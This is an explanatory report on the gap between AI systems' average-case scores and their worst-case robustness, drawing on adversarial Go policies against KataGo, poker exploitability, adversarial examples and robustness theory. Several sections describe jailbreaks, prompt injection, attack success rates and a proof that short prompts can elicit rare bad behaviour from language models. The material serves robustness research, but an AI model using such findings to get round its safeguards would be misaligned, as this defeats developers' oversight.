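# Average-Case Capability and Worst-Case Robustness in AI Evaluation

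## What average-case and worst-case scores measure

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games. Human amateurs beat this opponent, which reached only about 17 kyu, a novice's grade, on a public server. KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

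Wu's phrases correspond to two ways of evaluating an AI system. An average-case score is mean performance over a fixed set or distribution of tasks or opponents, such as a benchmark result or a game rating. Worst-case robustness is how well the system does against the most damaging input or opponent an attacker may use. Wang and colleagues ask whether raising a system's average-case score also improves its worst-case robustness. If it doesn't, developers need to work on robustness separately, rather than getting it as a by-product of making their systems more capable.

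### An expectation and a minimum

Write s(π, x) for the score that a system π gets on x, where x may be a test question, a picture or an opponent, and let higher scores be better. The average-case score is an expectation over a distribution D:

Average(π) = E[ s(π, x) ], with x drawn from D

Worst-case robustness is a minimum over a set T:

Worst(π) = min s(π, x), over every x in T

The set T comes from the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access they have and what counts as success. Without such limits, the minimum is trivial. Wang and colleagues allowed their adversary only legal Go moves, since an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign. A common threat model for image classifiers, given as an example in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. For language models,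 *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers by access. Some have the model's full internals, some see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and some see only the finished text. A threat model may also set an attack budget, which limits the attempts, computing, money or expert time the attacker may use.

The average weights each input x by its probability, so rare inputs have little effect on it, whereas the minimum does not depend on probability. If scores run from 0 to 1, a system can average 0.999 and still have a worst case of 0, provided that the inputs on which it fails completely have a total probability of at most 0.001. T can also contain inputs that D would never produce, such as a string of characters that no ordinary user would type.

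Much of the research literature works with a mixture of the two. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the ordinary aim of training, which is to make the average loss E[L(x)] small (a loss is a penalty for error, so here large numbers are bad). They then let an attacker add a change δ, from an allowed set S, to each picture:

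Adversarial risk = E[ max L(x + δ) ], with x drawn from D and the maximum over δ in S

This formula averages over worst cases. The picture is chosen at random, and the attacker then makes the most damaging change the rules permit. The formula also describes adversarial training, which is training a model on attacks found against it. Mądry and colleagues search for the most damaging permitted change to each training picture, then adjust the model to classify the changed picture correctly.

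### What an Elo rating averages

In games, the usual average-case score is the Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

Expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. Inverting the formula gives an implied lead of 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)) points for a player who scores a share E against opponents who all have the same rating.

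Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that fitted ratings settle exactly when each player's total predicted score equals their total actual score. Players with very different patterns of wins and losses can therefore have the same rating.

Suppose an agent scores 95% against each of 99 opponents who share one rating. The ratio 0.95/0.05, or 19, implies a rating lead of about 512 points. If a hundredth opponent with the same rating joins the pool and beats the agent every time, the agent's average becomes 99 × 95% / 100, or 94.05%, and its implied lead falls to about 480 points. This 32-point drop is small, since a player rated 32 points above another is expected to score about 55% against them. But the agent's worst-case score over the pool falls from 95% to 0%.

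| Pool of equally rated opponents | Average score | Implied rating lead | Worst case in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 ordinary opponents | 95% | about 512 | 95% |
| The same 99 and one who always wins | 94.05% | about 480 | 0% |
| The same 99 and 100 copies of the one who always wins | about 47.3% | about −19 | 0% |

The last row follows a warning from Balduzzi and colleagues that adding copies of an opponent the agent beats inflates its rating, and adding copies of one that beats it lowers the rating. The agent is identical in the last two rows, but its rating differs by about 500 points because the opponent that exploits its weakness appears more often in one than in the other. Tournament organisers decide how often that opponent appears, but once a system is in use, an attacker who knows the weakness can exploit it in every game.

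Elo also assumes transitivity, because it gives each player a single number. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, so Elo would predict an even contest between rock and scissors, though rock always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of those three pairings. KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs also form a cycle, and no three ratings can reproduce it. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo, at a moderate search setting, leads the top human by more than 600 points, but they chained together results from several programs and so assumed transitivity among them.

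### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory has a measure of the worst case that does not depend on who happens to be in the pool. Fix a player's strategy π and look for the strategy that does best against it. That strategy is the best response, b(π). Let V be the value of the game, the score that perfect play guarantees against any opponent. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define how far a player falls short as

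Exploitability(π) = V − s(π, b(π))

with the result averaged over the two seats at the table. Equivalently, exploitability is how much more a best response wins against this player than it could win against perfect play. In the worked example, if the players take turns at moving first, perfect play guarantees a score of one half. The agent scores 0 against its best response, so its exploitability is 0.5, the largest possible.

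In poker, the two kinds of score can be far apart. The three best programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were almost level, with less than 0.024 big blinds per hand between any two of them (the big blind is a forced opening bet). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested two of the three, and some older programs, against a simple method for exploiting them. The programs lost several big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand immediately loses only 0.75.

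Exploitability alone doesn't show how good a program is, though. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that has one losing line with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is clearly better. They suggest also measuring how hard the weakness is to find, for instance by how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This is why any worst-case result should be reported with an attack budget. A weakness that takes a year of expert work to find is a different practical problem from one that a novice can find in an afternoon.

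Exact exploitability is computable only for fairly small games, because a computer must work through the whole tree of possible play. Go has around 10^172 possible states. Researchers therefore search for a good attack and measure how well it does. Any attack a that they find satisfies

V − s(π, a) ≤ Exploitability(π)

because the best response does at least as much damage as any other strategy, by definition. Lisý and Bowling make the point about their own method: it plays legal poker, so it can never win more on average than the worst possible opponent would. A successful attack thus gives a lower bound on exploitability, and the true figure may be higher.

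The bound can be very loose. Lisý and Bowling tested their method on a player who calls every bet regardless of the cards. They calculated by hand that this player's exploitability was about 50 big blinds per hand. An attacker that could only fold or call won nothing. With larger bets available throughout the hand, the attacker won 34 big blinds per hand, and when it had to wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, it won 49. A tester who tried only the first attacker would have measured an exploitability of zero for a player who could lose an average of a quarter of their 200-big-blind stack per hand. Safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, face the same difficulty because they need an upper bound on the damage, and failed attacks don't provide one.

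### From games to language models

For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the average-case score is usually benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. Elo is also used, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes its use in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and their votes count as game results. Both kinds of score depend on thinking time, which is the computing a model spends on a problem when someone uses it rather than during training, and on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do.

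*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's results vary from task to task, relative to people. In its illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean on a mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a visual puzzle test. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the mean on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, so its profile was smoother. These are still average-case results, because nobody in the tests was trying to make the model fail. A model could be equally good at every task and still fail easily under attack.

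The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections, which Nasr and colleagues distinguish by whose wishes the attacker overrides. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one does not need a new jailbreak for each request.

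Developers respond with safeguards, which are all the measures meant to stop misuse, including training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking accounts. One method is adversarial training, which here uses known jailbreaks instead of altered pictures. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. A fixed test set instead contains old attacks, which a developer can learn to block without stopping new ones.

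The usual worst-case measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attack works within a stated budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleads, because researchers normally count goals met and not attacks that succeed. With a budget of k attempts per goal,

Attack success rate = share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds

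This has the same form as the adversarial risk of Mądry and colleagues. It takes the worst result among the attempts at each goal, then averages over goals. A universal jailbreak reverses this order, because the attacker must fix one input before its results are averaged over requests. The order can make a large difference. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, an attacker who may try all ten succeeds on 100% of requests, while the best single attack succeeds on 10%.

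The number of attempts can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of attack does. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the higher rate had 392 sampled answers per request to choose from, while the other was scored on one. In their own test on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, they sent plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, drew 50 answers to each under a setting that makes answers more varied, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An attack success rate is therefore close to uninterpretable without the number of attempts.

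### Where the comparison with games is loose

Go has rules that determine which moves are legal and who won, but language models have no such rules and no agreed definition of a loss. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers commonly have another language model judge whether an attack worked. These judges make mistakes, and the mistakes can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. The test requests can also fail to clearly break the rules they are meant to break. In a published set of ten that supposedly broke OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation, seven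 borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule.

The set T is also hard to define. For images, it makes sense to limit pixel changes because a large change can alter the correct answer. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a model that answers "dog" is right. A language model, however, is not supposed to give harmful help whatever the user types, so T includes every possible text, and some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. Rando and colleagues add that some inputs in T hardly count as attacks, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed.

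A language model has no minimax value to compute, because there is no agreed score and no agreed set. The full game of Go has one, though nobody can calculate it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studies Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It sets the zero of its Elo scale at a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so each rating is a distance from perfect play. Language models have no perfect player to measure from, so exploitability in the strict sense does not apply to them. A successful jailbreak still shows that the worst case is at least that bad under the tester's stated threat model.

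That bound is probably looser for text than for images. Automated methods could reliably find near-worst changes to an image by following the slope of the loss. The slope is much less useful for text, which comes in discrete pieces. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods. A low attack success rate may therefore be due more to a weak search for attacks than to the model's robustness.

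A language model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, whereas a chess program that always resigns has the worst possible exploitability. Evaluators therefore need to measure a language model's usefulness alongside its robustness, but usefulness is hard to score across open-ended tasks.

Adam Gleave, a co-author of the Go work, argues in Scientific American that if researchers cannot fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks. The argument has some force, because Go ought to favour the defender. KataGo learned the game against an opponent that was trying to win, while most of a language model's training text comes from people who were not trying to defeat it. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo must also answer every move without outside help, whereas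 a company that runs a chatbot can filter its inputs or close an attacker's account. On the other hand, someone attacking a chatbot is not limited to legal moves, as a Go player is.

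## What theory predicts about accuracy and robustness

Some mathematical results link worst-case robustness to a system's accuracy or size, while others show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. All of them concern simplified games, data or networks, so their relevance to real systems depends on how well their assumptions fit those systems.

### Self-play and cycles

The theoretical case for robust game programs starts with fictitious play, a 1949 procedure in which two players meet repeatedly and each round make a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average payoffs converge to the value of the game, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) states that the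 averaged strategies also converge to an equilibrium, so their exploitability shrinks towards zero. Convergence can fail when the game is not zero-sum, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium.

Convergence can be extremely slow. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which the two players' combined exploitability after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−1/k). For k = 10, the game has 116 actions per player, and halving the exploitability takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many rounds. Go may not behave like these games, but Robinson's theorem does not guarantee that a program trained for a realistic time will be hard to exploit.

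Practical self-play also omits the averaging. In the simplest form, a program trains against its latest version, and the developers keep the final version. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this works only if beating the latest version implies beating the earlier ones. They prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result is the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents.

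Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and

Score of v against w = v1·w2 − v2·w1

An agent beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and its margin is largest at a quarter turn. The best response to an agent on the rim is therefore the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from it. If self-play always moves to the best response, it returns to its starting agent after four rounds. Each version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, yet all four are equally exploitable. But a player who picks one of the four at random has an expected score of zero against everyone, which is perfect play in this game.

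Balduzzi and colleagues also compared four training methods on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide coins among several areas, and on a related continuous game. The final self-play agent did worst in both games. When they counted every agent that self-play had produced, self-play slightly beat two of the other methods in Blotto but still came last in the continuous game.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles matter less as players improve. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of that skill. The shape is widest at fairly weak play and narrows towards the best play.

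They prove that the wide part exists. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through their moves before the result is settled. Strategies can then recognise each other and win or lose on purpose, so for any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it. In Go, n is at least 1,000, which gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. They hypothesise that the narrow tip exists, and support this with tests on nine games. They also warn that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people, and mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

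The Go results fit this hypothesis poorly, as Wang and colleagues note. In the idealised version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so any cycle must lie within one layer. KataGo loses to its adversary, which loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This cycle would put a superhuman program in the same layer as amateurs it easily beats. The hypothesis might still hold very close to perfect play, if KataGo is further from perfect play than its rating suggests.

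### A data set where accuracy and robustness conflict

For image classifiers, standard accuracy is the average-case score, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after the most damaging change allowed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers of photographs and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a data set on which more accurate classifiers have to be less robust.

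Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, such as 3/√d.

With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

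Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average then points to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for any classifier on this data,

Robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19% for a classifier with 1% error and at most 76% for one with 4% error.

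The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and a classifier that errs on only 1% of all examples can err on at most a fifth of these. So when the strong and weak features disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, and the classifier then fails on at least 80% of them. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. The other 5% of examples cannot raise this limit, because classifying them correctly under attack would cause errors elsewhere.

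A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier reaches over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces the 95% classifier. More data would not help, because even the most accurate possible classifier is fragile in this setting.

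The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust using that feature alone. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed no such classifier exists. Human vision seems to be a counterexample for photographs, but they reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. On real data, they found that adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when training examples were scarce but lowered it as the training set grew.

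### Rare errors in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where a classifier can become much more robust only by becoming more accurate. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3. They examined how the share μ of the smaller sphere that it misclassifies relates to the distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error.

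The errors are furthest away, on average, when they all sit together in one round cap. In high dimensions even a small cap extends nearly to the equator, because almost all of the sphere's surface is near the equator. A single coordinate of a random point in d dimensions follows roughly a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. The edge of a cap with share μ is therefore at height Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A typical point starts near height zero, so

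Average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d

An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With d = 784, √d is 28.

| Error rate | Standard deviations | Largest average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.083 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.170 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 0.251 |

For comparison, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on this sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart. Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. The proof sketch by Gilmer and colleagues contains an extra factor of √2, which would give 0.12 and 0.24 for those two rates. The factor appears to be a mistake, because the distance from the equator to a nearby cap is almost exactly the cap's height above the equator, and their simulation with a million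 points matches the formula without it.

They also trained a network in 500 dimensions that made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. When they continued training a simpler network that was already perfect, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and errors reappeared after 1,000 steps. A perfect classifier is possible on this task, and the same simple network became perfect when it had unlimited training data.

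Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average pixel distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had a distance of 1.3, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 1.4% error but an estimated distance of 5.0. Training for robustness therefore increased the distance nearly fourfold without improving accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere argument alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

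### More data and more parameters

Robustness can also require more training data than accuracy does. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for data made of bell-curve clusters in d dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) summarises the gap as a factor of at least order √d. Ignoring constants, that means at least 28 times as many examples for data with 784 dimensions.

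Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result for model size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A small L means that no small change to the input can alter the output much. For a model with P parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow,

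L ≥ about √(nd/P)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits. Merely fitting the data takes about n parameters, but fitting it smoothly, with L around 1, takes about nd.

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that a given function matches the labels of n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly e^P meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about e^P × exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless P is at least about nd/L².

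A model that is too small cannot be both smooth and closely fitted, however its developers train it, so the law is an argument for scale. Bubeck and Sellke estimate the size needed for two datasets, though they call their estimates highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and they assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The law then requires 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10^5 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10^6. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the estimate is 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, while robustly trained networks in 2021 had 10^8 to 10^9. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet because networks were too small.

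However, the law gives a necessary condition for smoothness, not a sufficient one, so a larger model isn't guaranteed to be smooth. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites a 2023 analysis in which one type of network stays non-robust at every size, while another becomes robust once it has about nd parameters. The required size also depends on the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume that smooth functions of the data stay very close to their average. Under a weaker version of this assumption, their argument shows only that a smooth fit needs about n√d parameters. Peter recovers the original bound under the weaker assumption, but only for models that are not too large relative to the data.

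Developers can avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model fits the noise. The link to jailbreaks is even weaker, because the law covers only small changes to numerical inputs.

### A bound on prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, address prompts directly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it leaves some prompt that brings it out. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

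Model = α × bad component + (1 − α) × good component

A prompt shifts the weights in the way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Let β be the minimum average evidence, in natural logarithms, that one sentence typical of the bad component provides in its favour. The odds on the bad component start at about α to 1, so they are roughly even after log(1/α)/β such sentences. To bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1, it is enough to have

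Prompt length in sentences = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

Wolf and colleagues estimate from tests on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the result is (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10 = 2.6 sentences, even though α is only about two in a billion. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

Other precautions also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but they don't make the attack impossible. A fixed instruction to behave well adds length in proportion to its own, and choosing the best of k answers adds log(k)/β. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text.

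Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract its bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

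The mixture alone assumes very little, since any distribution can be split in two. The stronger assumption is that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one. A model that refused more firmly as a conversation became more suspicious might have no such component. Wolf and colleagues accept that limiting prompt length could protect a well-aligned model, and they recommend controlling the model's internal activity during use. Their proof covers neither that kind of control nor separate filters on inputs and outputs. The formula also has no term for capability. A more capable model might distinguish the two components more sharply, which would raise β and shorten the prompt needed, but the proof does not establish this.

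### A proof that larger models tolerate more

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, come to a more hopeful conclusion about size. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their model has a single simplified attention layer, the component that relates parts of the input to each other, and it learns linear relationships from N examples. The attacker can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. They prove that

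Worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C1·ρ·√(d/m) + C2·ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where d is the dimension of the task, m is the width of the attention layer's units, and C1 and C2 are constants. The second term shrinks as m grows. From this they conclude that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows as √m, so doubling the tolerance takes four times the width.

Zhang and colleagues checked their main derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but they largely assume the benefit of width rather than prove it. The factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity scales, and their lemma on sensitivity does not contain m. The third term also does not shrink as m grows, so for a fixed number of examples, the guaranteed tolerance levels off as the model gets wider.

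They then tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The attacker could only give wrong labels to some of the examples in the prompt, so these were not jailbreaks. The safe radius is the largest share of wrong labels at which the model still classified at least 70% of test items correctly. With four examples in the prompt, the results for three model families were:

| Family | Safe radius, from smallest to largest model |
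|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.5B: 0.37; 1.5B: 0.40; 3B: 0.60; 7B: 0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M: 0.13; 256M: 0.27; 590M: 0.30; 1.3B: 0.20 |
| Pythia | 1.4B: 0.31; 6.9B: 0.22 |

In all three families, the largest model tolerated less than a smaller one. With eight examples, the 7B Qwen model fell further behind the 3B model, at 0.47 against 0.59. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to depth, since the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28. But the 1.3B Cerebras model did worse than the 590M one despite having twice as many layers, and they attribute this to diminishing returns from depth.

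They also report that a power law fits the three smaller Qwen models with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be an exact fit). The rounded values in the table give an R² of only about 0.77, and the fit leaves out the 7B model. Across all 21 models, the safe radius had a correlation of 0.90 with ordinary accuracy. Part of that correlation comes from the definition of the safe radius, because a model that scores below 70% without an attack has almost no safe radius to measure.

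## The Go experiments: superhuman programs beaten by weak opponents

The results above concern simplified systems. The clearest evidence from a real system comes from the Go program KataGo, because researchers have measured both its strength and how badly it does against opponents trained to exploit it.

### How the adversaries learned

KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it is superhuman.

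The researchers froze one version of KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. Unlike in self-play, only the adversary learned, and only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would lose every game to the full KataGo, so training began against early, weak versions. Once the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more before each move.

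A high win rate alone would not reveal a weakness, because an attacker could get one by training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply, which would simply produce a better Go player. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how much computation the adversary used. KataGo's training took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 processor). In matches the adversary used 600 visits per move, and each evaluation by its network took about a fiftieth as much computation as one by KataGo's.

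### Two weaknesses

The pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of KataGo's total. The adversary secures one corner, scatters a few stones in the area KataGo controls, and passes. KataGo then passes too, which ends the game. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and that KataGo has won. Under the computer rules used in the match, the stones stay on the board, and empty areas that touch both colours count for neither side. KataGo won only three games in a sample of 250, although its estimated chance of winning after its last move was above 99.5% in every game.

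Some Go players objected that this was a quirk of computer scoring. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reply in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo trained mostly under these rules. But the attack was easy to defend against. Even a version that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search won only 8% of games once KataGo had 16 visits. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

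The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got the cyclic-adversary, which exposed a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. A person who had played for a few months might see how to save the ring. The error depends closely on the ring shape. Recolouring one stone to break the ring can greatly change KataGo's evaluation, even when this barely affects the score or the best moves.

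The cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14% of KataGo's computing. An earlier version, at 7.6%, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final version's results were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | no | 97.3% | 1,000 |
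| 1 million | no | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | no | 72% | 50 |

David Wu suggested that Go programs misjudge large rings, which are very rare in ordinary games. A rating based on such games would therefore hardly reflect the problem. Adam Gleave told Scientific American that the team had started to call such programs "typically superhuman", which is close to Wu's distinction between the average and the worst case.

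### What more thinking time did

More search helped KataGo against the cyclic-adversary, but slowly. Wang and colleagues estimate that 512 visits raise KataGo's rating by about 1,760 points over playing with no search. By the Elo formula, the version with search should lose about one game in 25,000 to the version without. Against the cyclic-adversary, KataGo won about 3% of games with 4,096 visits and 28% with 10 million, about 2,400 times as much search. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The 28% figure comes from only 50 games, so the 95% confidence interval for the adversary's 72% win rate runs from about 58% to 84%.

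More search might have helped only because KataGo built fewer rings. To check, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo picked a winning move in eight of the ten positions, so more search did improve its judgement of them.

However, those games came from an early version of the cyclic-adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 and set traps that took more moves to play out. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Unlimited search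 would eventually produce perfect play, but no practical amount removes this weakness.

### Other programs, human players and earlier versions

Without further training, the cyclic-adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but Gleave and colleagues note that the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games.

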